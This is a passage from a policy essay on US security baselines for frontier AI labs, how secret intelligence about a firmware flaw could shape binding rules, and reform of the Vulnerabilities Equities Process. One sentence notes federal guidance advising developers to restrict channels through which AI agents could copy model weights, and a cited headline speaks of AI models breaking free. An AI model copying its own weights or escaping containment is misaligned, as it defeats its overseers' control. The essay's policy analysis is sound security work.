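The closest thing to an official baseline is in section 5(e) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. The White House ordered the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director to write a joint strategy and guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". The memorandum defines that enterprise as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. Private labs are not agencies, so the baseline would not bind them directly, but an agency could require a lab that supplies it to follow the practices by writing them into a contract.

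Section 5(f) orders the NSA's director and the other two officials to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements. They may write these methods at "appropriate classification levels", and the government will publish them only "where appropriate". A lab that sells to the Pentagon could therefore have to pass a test without being able to read the method.

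Both documents were due on October 3, 2026, but apparently neither had been made public by early December. White House officials must review both before publication, so the documents could be late, under review, or finished but kept secret.

Other federal rules also cover only the government's own systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* tells the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to set baseline cybersecurity requirements for all such systems. *NSPM-12* (Baidwan, 2026), an opinion article by a technology vendor's security chief, points out that the committee can issue binding directives. CISA can do the same for civilian agencies, and it was preparing a directive on large language models in June, according to *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026). Defense contractors must protect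 sensitive information they handle for the government, but that duty does not generally extend to a lab's own model weights.

The government's published guidance for labs is advisory. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the ten practices from October, recommends that developers restrict the channels through which AI agents could copy weights and, where possible, allow network connections only to approved addresses. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. But the guidance's definition of an incident excludes actions that an adversary directs, so it doesn't cover a foreign spy hijacking an agent, although some of the same controls would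 slow the spy down.

Some of what the government wants from labs may be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models and that it was unclear who had access to it. Conner uses "licensing" to describe how he thinks the system works in practice. The June order that created Gold Eagle, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing.

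Congress has considered going further. A House bill from November would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release and generally to carry out its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would mainly look for dangerous capabilities, however, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they protect weights and vet staff, and recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The Pentagon would learn how good a supplier's security is, but the reporting rules would not set a minimum.

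Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses, and many have promised closer oversight of AI companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

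Some laws elsewhere bind labs, but only in general terms. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow their own plans. Neither law lists specific controls that an intelligence agency could have shaped.

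### Four ways to write the firmware rule

Suppose Congress lets officials write a binding baseline, and they want it to protect labs from the firmware flaw without revealing that they know a foreign service is using it. They could write the rule in four ways.

| Form | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Outcome against a stated attacker | The lab shall stop an OC5 attacker from copying its weights, even if the attacker has a working exploit for any one product in the data center. |
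| Control against a class of attack | The lab shall put all server-management systems on a separate network with no route to the internet, and accept logins only from computers that do nothing else. |
| Product or setting | By March 1, the lab shall turn off the remote login function in version 4 of Vendor V's management firmware. |
| Classified annex | Public text: The lab shall carry out the measures in Annex A. Secret text: Turn off that login function, and search the logs since February for these signs of an intruder. |

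The outcome rule reveals almost nothing, because everyone in the field already assumes that the best state hackers have zero-days. But it leaves each lab to find its own weak points, and some labs might never think to isolate their management networks.

An auditor can't inspect an outcome directly, but can test it by giving administrator control of one product to a friendly team and seeing whether the team can reach the weights. If a lab runs 300 products and each test takes a week, one team would need almost six years to test them all, so the auditor has to choose a sample. An auditor who knows about the firmware flaw could make sure the sample includes management firmware, and the choice would look random.

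The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, works in a similar way. Its public rule describes the kind of attack a plant must withstand, while restricted documents give details such as the attackers' weapons. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years.

The control on management networks is more useful to a lab because it specifies what engineers should build. It also reveals little, because the NSA and CISA have publicly recommended it since 2023. An auditor can check it by tracing the cables, reading the settings and trying to connect from an ordinary office computer. The control also works against flaws that nobody has found yet. However, it does not fix the flaws, and an intruder who already controls a server may be able to reach the management computer through a connection inside the machine.

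Officials with secret knowledge can help by choosing the right control, even if they never explain the choice. The SL5 draft, for example, requires AI chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A similar rule for management firmware would do little against this attack, though it would sound like an obvious answer. Signatures stop an intruder from installing altered firmware, but here the flaw is in the vendor's own signed version.

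Another control in the draft protects against flaws in a particular product without naming it. Thiergart and colleagues would have labs send traffic between sites through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer. If an attacker has a 10% chance of holding an exploit for each device, and the two chances are independent, the chance of holding both is 1%. They might not be independent, because manufacturers sometimes use the same software library.

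The rule that names the vendor is the easiest to follow and check. Engineers know exactly which setting to change, and an auditor can query all 20,000 servers with a script. But anyone who reads the rule also learns where to look for a flaw that has no patch. CISA avoids this problem in its public catalog of flaws that attackers are exploiting, which civilian agencies must fix by set deadlines. It adds only flaws that have a public identification number and a clear way to deal with them. Rules about specific products therefore work best after the vendor has learned of the flaw.

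A classified annex can be just as precise while keeping the details from the public. But as with a cleared briefing, most of the engineers can't read it. The auditor also needs a clearance and can't tell the lab's investors why the lab failed the audit. Federal law generally stops an agency from penalizing a company under an unpublished rule unless the company had actual and timely notice of it, so officials would have to show the annex to someone at every lab before they could enforce it.

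Secret requirements work better when a manufacturer can build them into a product. Electronic equipment gives off stray signals that a spy can sometimes read from outside a room, and the US government has long set limits on them under the name TEMPEST. The SL5 draft cites the main TEMPEST test standard, but the government has blacked out the limits in the standard's public copy. A cleared manufacturer can build to the secret limits and have the NSA certify the product, which customers can then buy without seeing the limits. But a lab can't buy its own network ready-made, so this approach would not solve the firmware problem.

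The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tried more than one of these forms. In July 2021, after criminals forced the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline, it ordered pipeline companies to take specific cybersecurity measures and restricted who could read the order. The companies complained that the measures didn't suit their equipment. A year later the TSA published a new version that set outcomes and let the companies propose how to achieve them.

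For the firmware flaw, the control on management networks looks like the best choice. It blocks the foreign service's most likely route, and any competent auditor can check it. The government could also tell a few cleared auditors to check that control first.

### What a reader can infer from a rule

A binding rule, like a public advisory, gives each lab a reason to change its network other than a secret warning. A foreign intelligence service may instead wonder why the government wrote the rule. How much it learns depends on how many reasons besides secret intelligence could explain the rule.

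A rule against windows in the room that holds the weights could be a response to cameras, burglars or eavesdropping equipment. But a rule that a model must take the same time to answer every request, which RAND includes in SL5, makes sense mainly if attackers can learn something from differences in timing. Researchers have published timing attacks since the 1990s, so the rule reveals nothing new now. Before the first of those papers, it would have revealed the technique, just as publishing IBM's secret design rules for DES would have revealed the attack they were designed to resist.

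New rules in a baseline attract more attention than old ones because readers can quickly compare two versions. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their baseline as an overlay, a list of additions to NIST's standard catalog of controls, partly because this format clearly shows what is new. That is helpful in a public draft by a group with no sources to protect, but an overlay written by the NSA would show which concerns the NSA had added to NIST's.

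Naming a product narrows the search for the flaw more than any other detail. Officials can obscure which product matters by adding rules for others. This slows down a criminal who knows nothing about the flaw and has to examine every setting on the list, but it helps less against the foreign service, which only has to check whether the list covers its own way in.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the difference. Experts could name 400 settings worth changing in a data center, and the authors choose some of them. As in the earlier example, the foreign service initially sees a 5% chance of a leak and thinks a leak would have a 60% chance of putting its login function on the list. It assumes that without a leak, the authors picked at random. Each setting takes a lab 40 hours of work.

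| Settings in the baseline | Chance the function appears without a leak | Service's suspicion if it appears | Criminal's chance of examining the right one first | Work for each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 93% | 100% | 40 hours |
| 20 | 5% | 39% | 5% | 800 hours |
| 100 | 25% | 11% | 1% | 4,000 hours |
| 200 | 50% | 6% | 0.5% | 8,000 hours |

With 20 settings, the criminal has a lot of searching to do, though an AI model would speed it up. But the source is still in serious danger. Getting the foreign service's suspicion back down to about 6% takes 200 settings, or roughly four years of one engineer's time at each lab.

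Padding also makes the baseline less precise. A lab that receives 200 rules will start with the ones that are cheap to implement or that it understands, and it may reach the important one last. If the government marks that rule as urgent, it reveals what the padding was meant to hide. The other rules also have to be worth following. Engineers who find a few pointless ones will begin to doubt the rest, and experts who review the list may ask questions that the government can't answer.

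A broad control is another way to hide the reason for a rule. The SL5 draft calls for shielded cabinets that weaken stray signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, at all frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so a reader can't tell which frequencies leak anything useful. An engineer who knew could perhaps fix one component for much less money. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce labs' productivity and collaboration, as many broad controls would.

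Officials can make a new rule less conspicuous by publishing updates on a fixed schedule. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so a patch released then attracts little notice, though it would look urgent on any other day. But a fixed schedule delays new rules, by three months on average if the baseline changes every six months. In the earlier example, a foreign service with the firmware exploit caused an expected loss of $300 million a year, so a three-month delay would cost about $75 million. NIST's catalog would be far too slow for this purpose, since seven years passed between its fourth and fifth full revisions.

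Governments can also announce a threat before they write a rule about it. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused China-based companies of distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A House bill from October would have NIST write voluntary standards against such attacks (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Those standards would not reveal a secret, because the agencies have already made the accusation.

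### Why an agency might leave a rule out

Careful wording can protect a source, but an effective rule can still end an agency's own use of a flaw. Foreign organizations read American security guidance, so if the baseline tells labs to isolate their management networks, a foreign ministry may do the same, and the agency loses its access. If the baseline bans the affected vendor's firmware, researchers will want to know why, and the vendor will probably look for the flaw and fix it.

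An agency in this position would rather leave the rule out. If it can't, it has reason to prefer a rule that states only a vague outcome, because each lab then finds its own solution and foreign targets learn nothing from the rule. It might also suggest a classified annex, a distant deadline or the words "where feasible". All of these have innocent uses, so the agency's motive is hard to prove.

Public evidence shows that agencies care about standards for this reason, but not that they have kept anything out of an AI baseline. The Dual_EC files point to a weakness that the NSA put into a standard, which is worse than an omission. The Intercept reported in December 2014, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the NSA had spied on the trade association for mobile phone networks, partly to learn of planned security changes that could affect the agency's access. But in 2023 the NSA joined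 CISA in recommending isolated management networks, advice that its foreign targets could also read. Either no valuable access depended on targets lacking such networks, or the agency decided that defense mattered more.

NSPM-11 assigns three officials, whose organizations all collect intelligence, to write the national security baseline in coordination with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. The memorandum's public text does not require anyone to record what the officials leave out or why. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) would not fill this gap, because its board reviews individual flaws, not rules about whole classes of equipment.

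Outsiders can't tell when a baseline deliberately leaves out a product whose flaw nobody else knows about. A data center contains hundreds of products and any baseline will name only a few, so a missing name isn't evidence of a hidden flaw. The omission of a common control is more informative. Suppose nine out of ten comparable baselines require a certain control and the government's does not. An honest author would leave it out 10% of the time. If an author protecting intelligence access would leave it out 80% of the time, a reader who initially saw a 5% chance of such a motive should raise that to about 30%, which is enough to justify asking why the control is missing but not to accuse the author of hiding something.

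The SL5 draft shows how easily an innocent gap can look suspicious. Its detailed protections for boot firmware, the code that starts a machine, cover AI chips. For other components, it relies on existing rules, such as a government instruction that requires checks on every component that supports them. The draft explains that this first version covers only measures that labs must plan years ahead, such as new chips and buildings. Nothing suggests that anyone steered it away from server firmware, though a suspicious reader might notice that it thanks Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's hacking unit.

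A better test is to compare what the government tells labs with what it does on its own classified networks. An agency that knows of a dangerous flaw has a strong reason to protect its own machines. If the rules for those machines required isolated management networks and the baseline for labs didn't, officials would have to explain the difference. But they might have a good explanation, such as cost, and they can keep the most revealing rules for their own networks secret.

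Reviewers who can read the drafts have a much better chance of detecting outside pressure on a baseline. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had updated its description of the attackers that nuclear plants must withstand. The NRC's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected to them. The GAO concluded that this created the appearance that the NRC had considered what companies could afford as well as what terrorists could do. The public would have seen only the final rule, without its restricted details. A cleared reviewer could look for pressure from an intelligence agency in the same way.

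### How much secret knowledge does a baseline need?

A good baseline needs less secret knowledge than the agencies' advantages might suggest. RAND found real examples in public sources for most of the attacks it lists, and the most useful defenses don't depend on knowing the attacker's plan. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." Cutting the number of people and programs that can reach a lab's weights shrinks that surface, which makes many attacks harder at once, including ones nobody has discovered.

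If the 2025 claim that no lab met SL3 was right, the labs' main problem then was that they had not yet implemented publicly known security measures, and a secret briefing would not have fixed that. A baseline based on public knowledge is also easier to justify, because officials can publish their reasons and outsiders can correct the officials' mistakes.

Public knowledge is less reliable as a guide to the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on public cases will therefore be too low. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Someone who had seen how such attacks succeed could judge whether eight is too many, or whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

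Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to guard against foreign spies. Their draft uses a disclosure form modeled on the government's, but a lab can check the answers only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. They think labs may need the government's help, and an agency could give it without explaining how it knows an applicant is lying.

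They also ask whether any long-distance connection between data centers can withstand an attack by a top-tier state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, labs would have to carry large transfers by hand on physical media, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. The NSA probably knows more about this than anyone who worked on the draft. But if it publicly answered no, foreign users of the same devices would stop trusting them, and the agency could lose whatever access it had. If it answered yes whenever that was true, people would start to interpret its silence as a no.

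The NSA has partly answered this question through its own rules. One of its programs lets agencies protect classified data with two layers of approved commercial encryption, and the "Rule of Two" in the SL5 draft comes from that program. If the NSA knew that this arrangement was weak, it would be risking its own government's secrets by allowing it. A lab that used the same approved devices in the same way would benefit from the agency's judgment without learning what it was based on.

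## Who should weigh lab security against intelligence and offensive use?

A lab can rely on the NSA's judgment about encryption when the agency protects its own secrets with the same devices. But when the agency is using a flaw to spy, its interests conflict with the lab's, and someone has to choose between them. Under the U.S. government's charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), White House staff coordinate that choice so that no single agency leads it. People who have worked inside the system disagree about whether this is enough, and some think the government shouldn't weigh flaws one at a time.

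### Why keep flaws at all?

*Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (Aitel and Tait, 2016) made one of the fullest public cases for keeping software flaws secret. Dave Aitel had worked for the NSA and Matt Tait for GCHQ. They argued that hacking has replaced riskier kinds of spying. An agency that wanted to tap a phone line abroad once had to risk somebody's life, and it got only fragments of what it wanted. Hackers can collect much more without leaving home. If agencies lose their zero-days, Aitel and Tait wrote, they will fall back on more dangerous methods or on bulk collection that sweeps in innocent people.

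They also pointed out that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea don't limit themselves in this way. They stressed that a patch can expose old operations, because a target that has recorded its own network traffic can search it for signs that the flaw was used. The agency may not learn until much later which operations the target has found, and in the meantime the target can study the agency's hidden software.

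Some reformers suggested letting agencies use each flaw for a short time before reporting it. Aitel and Tait called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". They estimated that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw, and that very few people can build exploits that work reliably against modern defenses. A one-year limit would often end an operation before its results justified the effort.

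Finally, they doubted that reporting flaws protects many people. Most break-ins don't involve zero-days, and they saw no clear evidence that Russia and China were using the same ones as the United States. CyberSecPolitics (2020), Aitel's blog, gave the example of Microsoft Word, where losing one exploit would barely affect China if it has an almost unlimited supply.

In 2016, nobody could test the claim about overlap. Since then, AI has weakened two of these arguments. If both countries search the same software with similar models, their collections will probably overlap more. Exploits are also less scarce, because AI models can write in hours what once took an experienced professional weeks or months, according to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*.

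AI doesn't stop a target from searching its old recordings, though. In the firmware case, this may be the agency's best argument, because a patch could lead a foreign ministry to discover two years of American spying. The agency could remove its hidden software before telling the vendor, but that takes time, and the foreign service could be copying a lab's weights in the meantime.

Aitel and Tait wanted the government to set goals instead of debating individual flaws. One example was to give the Defense Department first claim on flaws in anything commonly used in Iran. Another was to make sure Microsoft fixed the Word flaws that Chinese hackers were finding, while pretending that an American search had discovered them.

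That second example closely matches the firmware case, and their method would favor the labs if the president made it a goal to keep foreign services away from frontier model weights. Officials would then report the firmware flaw under a cover story as soon as the source described how the foreign service was using it. But if the president set no such goal, the labs would have less protection than they have now, because nobody would have to consider their interests when deciding what to do about each flaw. Just Security's *A Response to “The Tech”* objects that a process built around strategic intelligence would defeat the VEP's other purposes, and that oversight of zero-days also protects civil liberties.

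### Why report almost everything?

In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a panel that President Obama had appointed to review surveillance came close to recommending automatic disclosure. It advised the government to get zero-days patched quickly. In rare cases, agencies could briefly use one for high-priority intelligence, after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the request. Civil liberties groups asked for something similar, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). They wanted the government to review flaws individually, publish regular reports and disclose them all after a short time.

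Their main argument is that Americans and foreigners run the same software, so a flaw that an agency keeps for use abroad stays open at home too. Common Dreams' *We Shouldn't Wait Another Fifteen Years* (2016) noted that the NSA had bought flaws from the French dealer Vupen, and that the industry resisted giving buyers exclusive rights. If an agency buys a flaw without exclusive rights, the dealer's other customers may have it from the start.

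Theft strengthens the argument. Peter Williams sold the stolen American tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that has publicly claimed to sell only to customers outside NATO. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker in February 2026 and said the broker had resold the tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to the Greek news report *Κυρώσεις των ΗΠΑ σε ρωσικό δίκτυο για κλοπή και πώληση κυβερνοόπλων* from Dnews.

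A secret software flaw can quickly become a public emergency. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes how researchers used an OpenAI model in August 2026 to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. They told PHP's developers, who spent two months on a fix. Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaw four days before the developers announced it, according to *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a Hindustan Times opinion article by a former Pentagon official. In October the NSA told organizations that couldn't fix their sites immediately to take them offline.

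If a US agency had found this flaw in July and kept it secret, it could have used it for about three months before the fix came out. If the attackers had also found it but the researchers hadn't, the attacks would have started before anyone was working on a repair. But disclosure did not keep attackers away, even with two months of quiet work by the right people. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from somebody involved in the repair.

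Susan Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, made a more general objection in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy* (2016). She wrote that the point of disclosure is to get the flaw patched. If the agency discloses a flaw and nobody installs a patch, the country has lost intelligence and gained nothing.

The PHP figures suggest this danger is smaller for Americans than for some of the people their agencies spy on. Che reports that a week after the announcement, owners had patched more than a quarter of the exposed American services but only 4% of the Chinese ones. An agency that disclosed such a flaw could therefore have kept some of its access in China for a while, although its most valuable targets probably patch faster than the average Chinese website. In the firmware case, the labs could patch within days, so slow patching elsewhere would reduce the agency's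 loss more than the labs'.

### Can better rules settle the argument?

Hennessey divides the VEP's critics into people who accept that the government should sometimes keep a flaw but don't trust the process, and people who think it should never keep one. Better rules can satisfy only the first group, for whom Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake wrote *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016). Both had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council. They thought an agency might reasonably keep a flaw while it was the only way to carry out a lawful wiretap on a suspect, at least until the investigation ended. They also thought the VEP was working as intended, but feared that a later president could quietly weaken it.

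Former White House officials wanted the government to publish its general criteria, the number of flaws it found, the number it disclosed and how long it kept them. They argued that these totals would not reveal how an agency had found a particular flaw. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reported that they worried secrecy about the process was reducing public trust in the government. The 2017 charter gave them the criteria and the names of the agencies on the board, which had been classified. The public still doesn't know how many flaws the government finds or how long it keeps them.

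Their plan to move the VEP's secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security was more controversial. Hennessey thought the department had too little expertise for the hard cases and would give the public only an appearance of independence. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, preferred the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that deals with cybersecurity across the government. They acknowledged there was little public evidence of intelligence agencies manipulating the process, but thought the risk was real. In the firmware case, a new secretariat would probably not change the vote. It might notice sooner that the submitting agency had waited months to send in the flaw, and it would have no operations of its own to protect when it recorded the dispute.

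Schwartz and Knake also wanted to stop agencies from signing agreements with exploit sellers that prevent disclosure. Hennessey replied that exclusive rights cost so much more that the government would have to do without many tools. Kenway and Garcia backed the ban anyway, but they would respect an ally's request for secrecy. They recognized that sellers could get around the ban by breaking into a device for the customer without handing over the flaw. Their version of the ban would help labs if a broker had sold the agency the firmware flaw, but not if GCHQ had supplied it.

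Once the board decides to report a flaw, Kenway and Garcia would give the agency 14 business days to tell the vendor, or 48 hours if adversaries are already using it. The charter only sets a goal of seven business days. The 48-hour limit would clearly help in the firmware case, but it starts after the board's decision. A deadline for appeals would help the labs more, because if the agency appealed to the National Security Council, they could wait for months before the 48 hours began.

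Defenders of the existing process can say that it already requires agencies to give up a great deal. When the White House published the 2017 charter, FCW quoted a speaker who said the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" for defense. The public can't check this, because the agencies don't describe what they have given up.

### What the AI flood does to the process

Michael Daniel ran the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) for President Obama, so his change of mind carries some weight. In *After the Flood*, he and Jason Healey argued in September 2026 that the coming wave of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the United States decides which ones to keep secret, and their subtitle calls for moving beyond the VEP. Two months earlier, Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, had predicted that AI might bring back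 the kind of security crisis he remembered from the early 2000s. In January 2003 a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer exploited one common flaw so widely that the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week.

If Healey is right, more damage will come from widespread flaws and less from carefully disguised intrusions. Keeping a flaw in common software secret would then be more dangerous, because its discovery could affect thousands of organizations at once. But quiet, targeted operations, such as the theft of model weights, might get less attention. A board busy with emergencies like the one involving PHP could easily postpone its annual review of an obscure firmware flaw.

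How many experts the VEP needs depends partly on how many flaws the government holds. Aitel and Tait wrote in 2016 that the VEP would need thousands of experts to understand hundreds of flaws a year. Fortune reported that Healey estimated that same month, with what he called moderate confidence, that the NSA held only dozens. He had expected hundreds. If he was right, a few dozen good specialists could probably have managed, and their objection was exaggerated. The objection is much stronger in 2026, when one month of testing with a frontier model might find more flaws than the NSA held in 2016.

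Bulk discovery also removes one of Aitel and Tait's objections to disclosure. They thought that reporting flaws one at a time did very little for security, but that giving a vendor hundreds at once might help. An agency could now do this by running a frontier model on the management firmware and reporting everything the model found, along with the flaw the agency had been using. The vendor would repair the product more thoroughly than after a single report, and the foreign service would find it harder to tell which flaw had prompted the search.

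Such a program would cost money, and the vendor might not keep up. CyberSecPolitics (2016) complained that the government "is not a catch-all vulnerability bounty program" and has no budget to become one. AI has made finding vulnerabilities cheaper, but not the checking and patching that slowed Project Glasswing. A paper summarized in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated national and international effort by governments, vendors, operators of essential services and emergency response teams. The security company Rapid7 also called for updates to the VEP as part of a broader AI agenda.

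In 2020 CyberSecPolitics suggested the opposite way to deal with the volume, which was to give agencies blanket approval to use exploits in fast-moving missions and hold the VEP review afterward. There would be exceptions when a target had discovered the operation or when someone else was using the flaw. The firmware flaw would qualify for an exception once the source reported. Until then, the agency could use the flaw even though no outside official had asked what it exposed.

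### Should Congress write the process into law?

The most serious attempt so far was the Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking (PATCH) Act of 2017, a bipartisan bill that never passed. According to Kenway and Garcia, it would have given the review board a basis in law and required yearly reports to Congress and the government's privacy watchdog, with an unclassified version for the public. The Department of Homeland Security, rather than the agency that found the flaw, would have told the vendor about it.

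The bill would have had both benefits and drawbacks for AI labs. A lab could more easily trust a decision from Homeland Security, which has no spying operations to protect. But the bill did not guarantee a permanent seat for the Energy Department, a natural ally of the labs. It also excluded agencies that do not belong to the National Security Council, even when a flaw affected the industries they are responsible for.

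Franklin and Wilson (2017), in *Rules of the Road*, called for legislation a week after the White House published its charter. Congress instead required yearly reports, whose public part contains much less than Schwartz and Knake asked for.

Schwartz and Knake preferred an executive order, which would bind agencies while letting a later president change course openly. Hennessey objected that Congress pays for hacking tools and for cybersecurity separately, so an order that made agencies hand over their tools for defensive purposes might interfere with its control of spending. She added that a binding order could also stop the United States from promising an ally that it would keep a shared flaw secret. She thought a law might work better because Congress could also require companies to fix the flaws the government reports, which a president can't easily do by executive order.

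Kenway and Garcia proposed a narrower law that would move the secretariat, require reports and ban secrecy agreements with sellers, but leave the White House to decide which interests the board weighs. That discretion is sensible in a field that changes this fast, since a statute from 2021 would hardly have mentioned model weights. But the law would do nothing for labs unless the president chose to add their interests.

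The AI security bills introduced late in 2026 cover model testing and reports from Pentagon suppliers, so even if they passed, the executive branch would still choose between a lab's security and an agency's operations.

### Who speaks for the labs?

Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy have some reason to care about AI labs, but no member of the Equities Review Board (ERB) has the job of representing them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the labs best, but Commerce also has to consider exports and every other American company.

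The labs have a place in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But Gold Eagle handles only the flaws people report to it, so a lab there has no say over a flaw that the NSA found itself and wants to keep.

Gold Eagle could still be useful in the firmware case after the ERB decides to disclose. Anyone can submit a flaw anonymously through its public reporting site, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The agency could report the firmware flaw there and avoid an awkward call from the NSA to the vendor.

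Putting a lab employee on the ERB would be a poor solution, because that person would hear about flaws in competitors' and suppliers' products, and the lab might be selling the NSA the model that found those flaws. The table gives three alternatives.

| Remedy | How the rule might read | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A representative | An official from outside the intelligence agencies joins the ERB whenever a flaw affects products that AI labs use. | Adapted from Kenway and Garcia, who proposed extra members for privacy and for particular cases |
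| A new question in Annex B | Could someone use this flaw to copy a frontier model's weights, and what could they do with the copy? | An original suggestion |
| Automatic review | The ERB reconsiders any flaw it has kept that would help an attacker get past a control in the government's security baseline for labs. | An original suggestion, modeled on the charter's rule about flaws that adversaries are using |

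An extra vote for the labs would rarely matter. The 2010 version of the VEP decided by majority, so if the ERB's ten members split six to four in favor of keeping the firmware flaw, another vote against would only make it six to five. A representative would help more by knowing, or finding out, which labs run the firmware and how close it is to their weights. Any member with an interest in a flaw can also contest the decision, so the representative could take the case to the White House even if Energy and Homeland Security had given up.

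The representative's independence depends partly on which agency it sits in. Kenway and Garcia worried that a privacy office inside the Justice Department would repeat the position of the department or the FBI. CAISI could have the same problem inside the Commerce Department. They proposed a deputy for civil liberties in the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a deputy for AI security there would be similarly independent. But that deputy would be one more person who had to know what the source reported about the foreign service.

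The new question for Annex B is the easiest of the three remedies to adopt, and it reveals no secrets, since it is already widely known that foreign services want model weights. It could also change the decision. In the earlier example, where the loss was $1 billion, keeping the firmware flaw made sense as long as the chance of rediscovery stayed below about 13% a year. Suppose the question led someone to ask the labs, and the estimated loss rose to $3 billion. If the flaw was still worth $40 million a year and the chance of its use against a lab was still 30%, the limit would fall to 40 ÷ (0.3 × 3,000), or about 4.4%. That is below RAND's figure of 5.76%, the lowest yearly estimate available, so the board should report the flaw without waiting for a source to warn it.

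The $3 billion figure is as much a guess as the $1 billion figure was. The agency that wants to keep the flaw could also answer the question in one line with a low number. The question would be much more useful if someone else, such as a representative for the labs, had to answer it in writing.

Automatic review would cover flaws that the ERB kept before anyone was thinking about AI labs. Suppose the board reviewed the firmware flaw in January, and in March the government published a baseline requiring labs to isolate their management networks. Without automatic review, the board might not look at the flaw again for another ten months. If a foreign service had already secretly found it, the expected loss over those months would be $250 million, at the earlier rate of $300 million a year. However, the board would have no new evidence about the foreign service in March. It would learn only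 that another part of the government now thought labs depended on that network, and it might well reach the same decision.

The rule's wording would cause arguments. The firmware flaw lets an intruder who has already got past the controls isolating the management network take over the servers on it. An agency could say that the flaw leaves those controls intact, so the rule would have to cover flaws that a control is meant to contain as well as flaws that defeat it. Like the existing rule for flaws in active use, the rule could also miss flaws that agencies keep out of the VEP because of promises to sellers or allies.

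A more serious problem is that automatic review would give agencies another reason to weaken the baseline. The NSA's director, who helps write it, would want to leave out any rule that could reopen the decision on a flaw his agency was using. The government could avoid this by basing the trigger on a list that intelligence agencies don't write, such as RAND's security levels or the SL5 draft.

### What about everyone else?

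Hospitals and the Department of Health and Human Services don't have seats on the ERB either. In the firmware case this hardly matters, because a patch that the board approves for the labs' sake goes to hospitals too. But the agency might offer to warn five labs privately if the labs' representative drops the objection. Accepting would fulfill the representative's duty to the labs while leaving hospitals without a patch. That is another reason to tie any private warning to a date for telling the vendor.

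The board's time is also limited. If stolen weights count as a loss of billions, nearly every flaw in a lab's equipment will look more urgent than a flaw in an insulin pump that no lab uses. Having a good advocate for the labs would then make the pump's owners wait longer, even though they have fewer technicians and may not know that anyone is looking for flaws in the pump.

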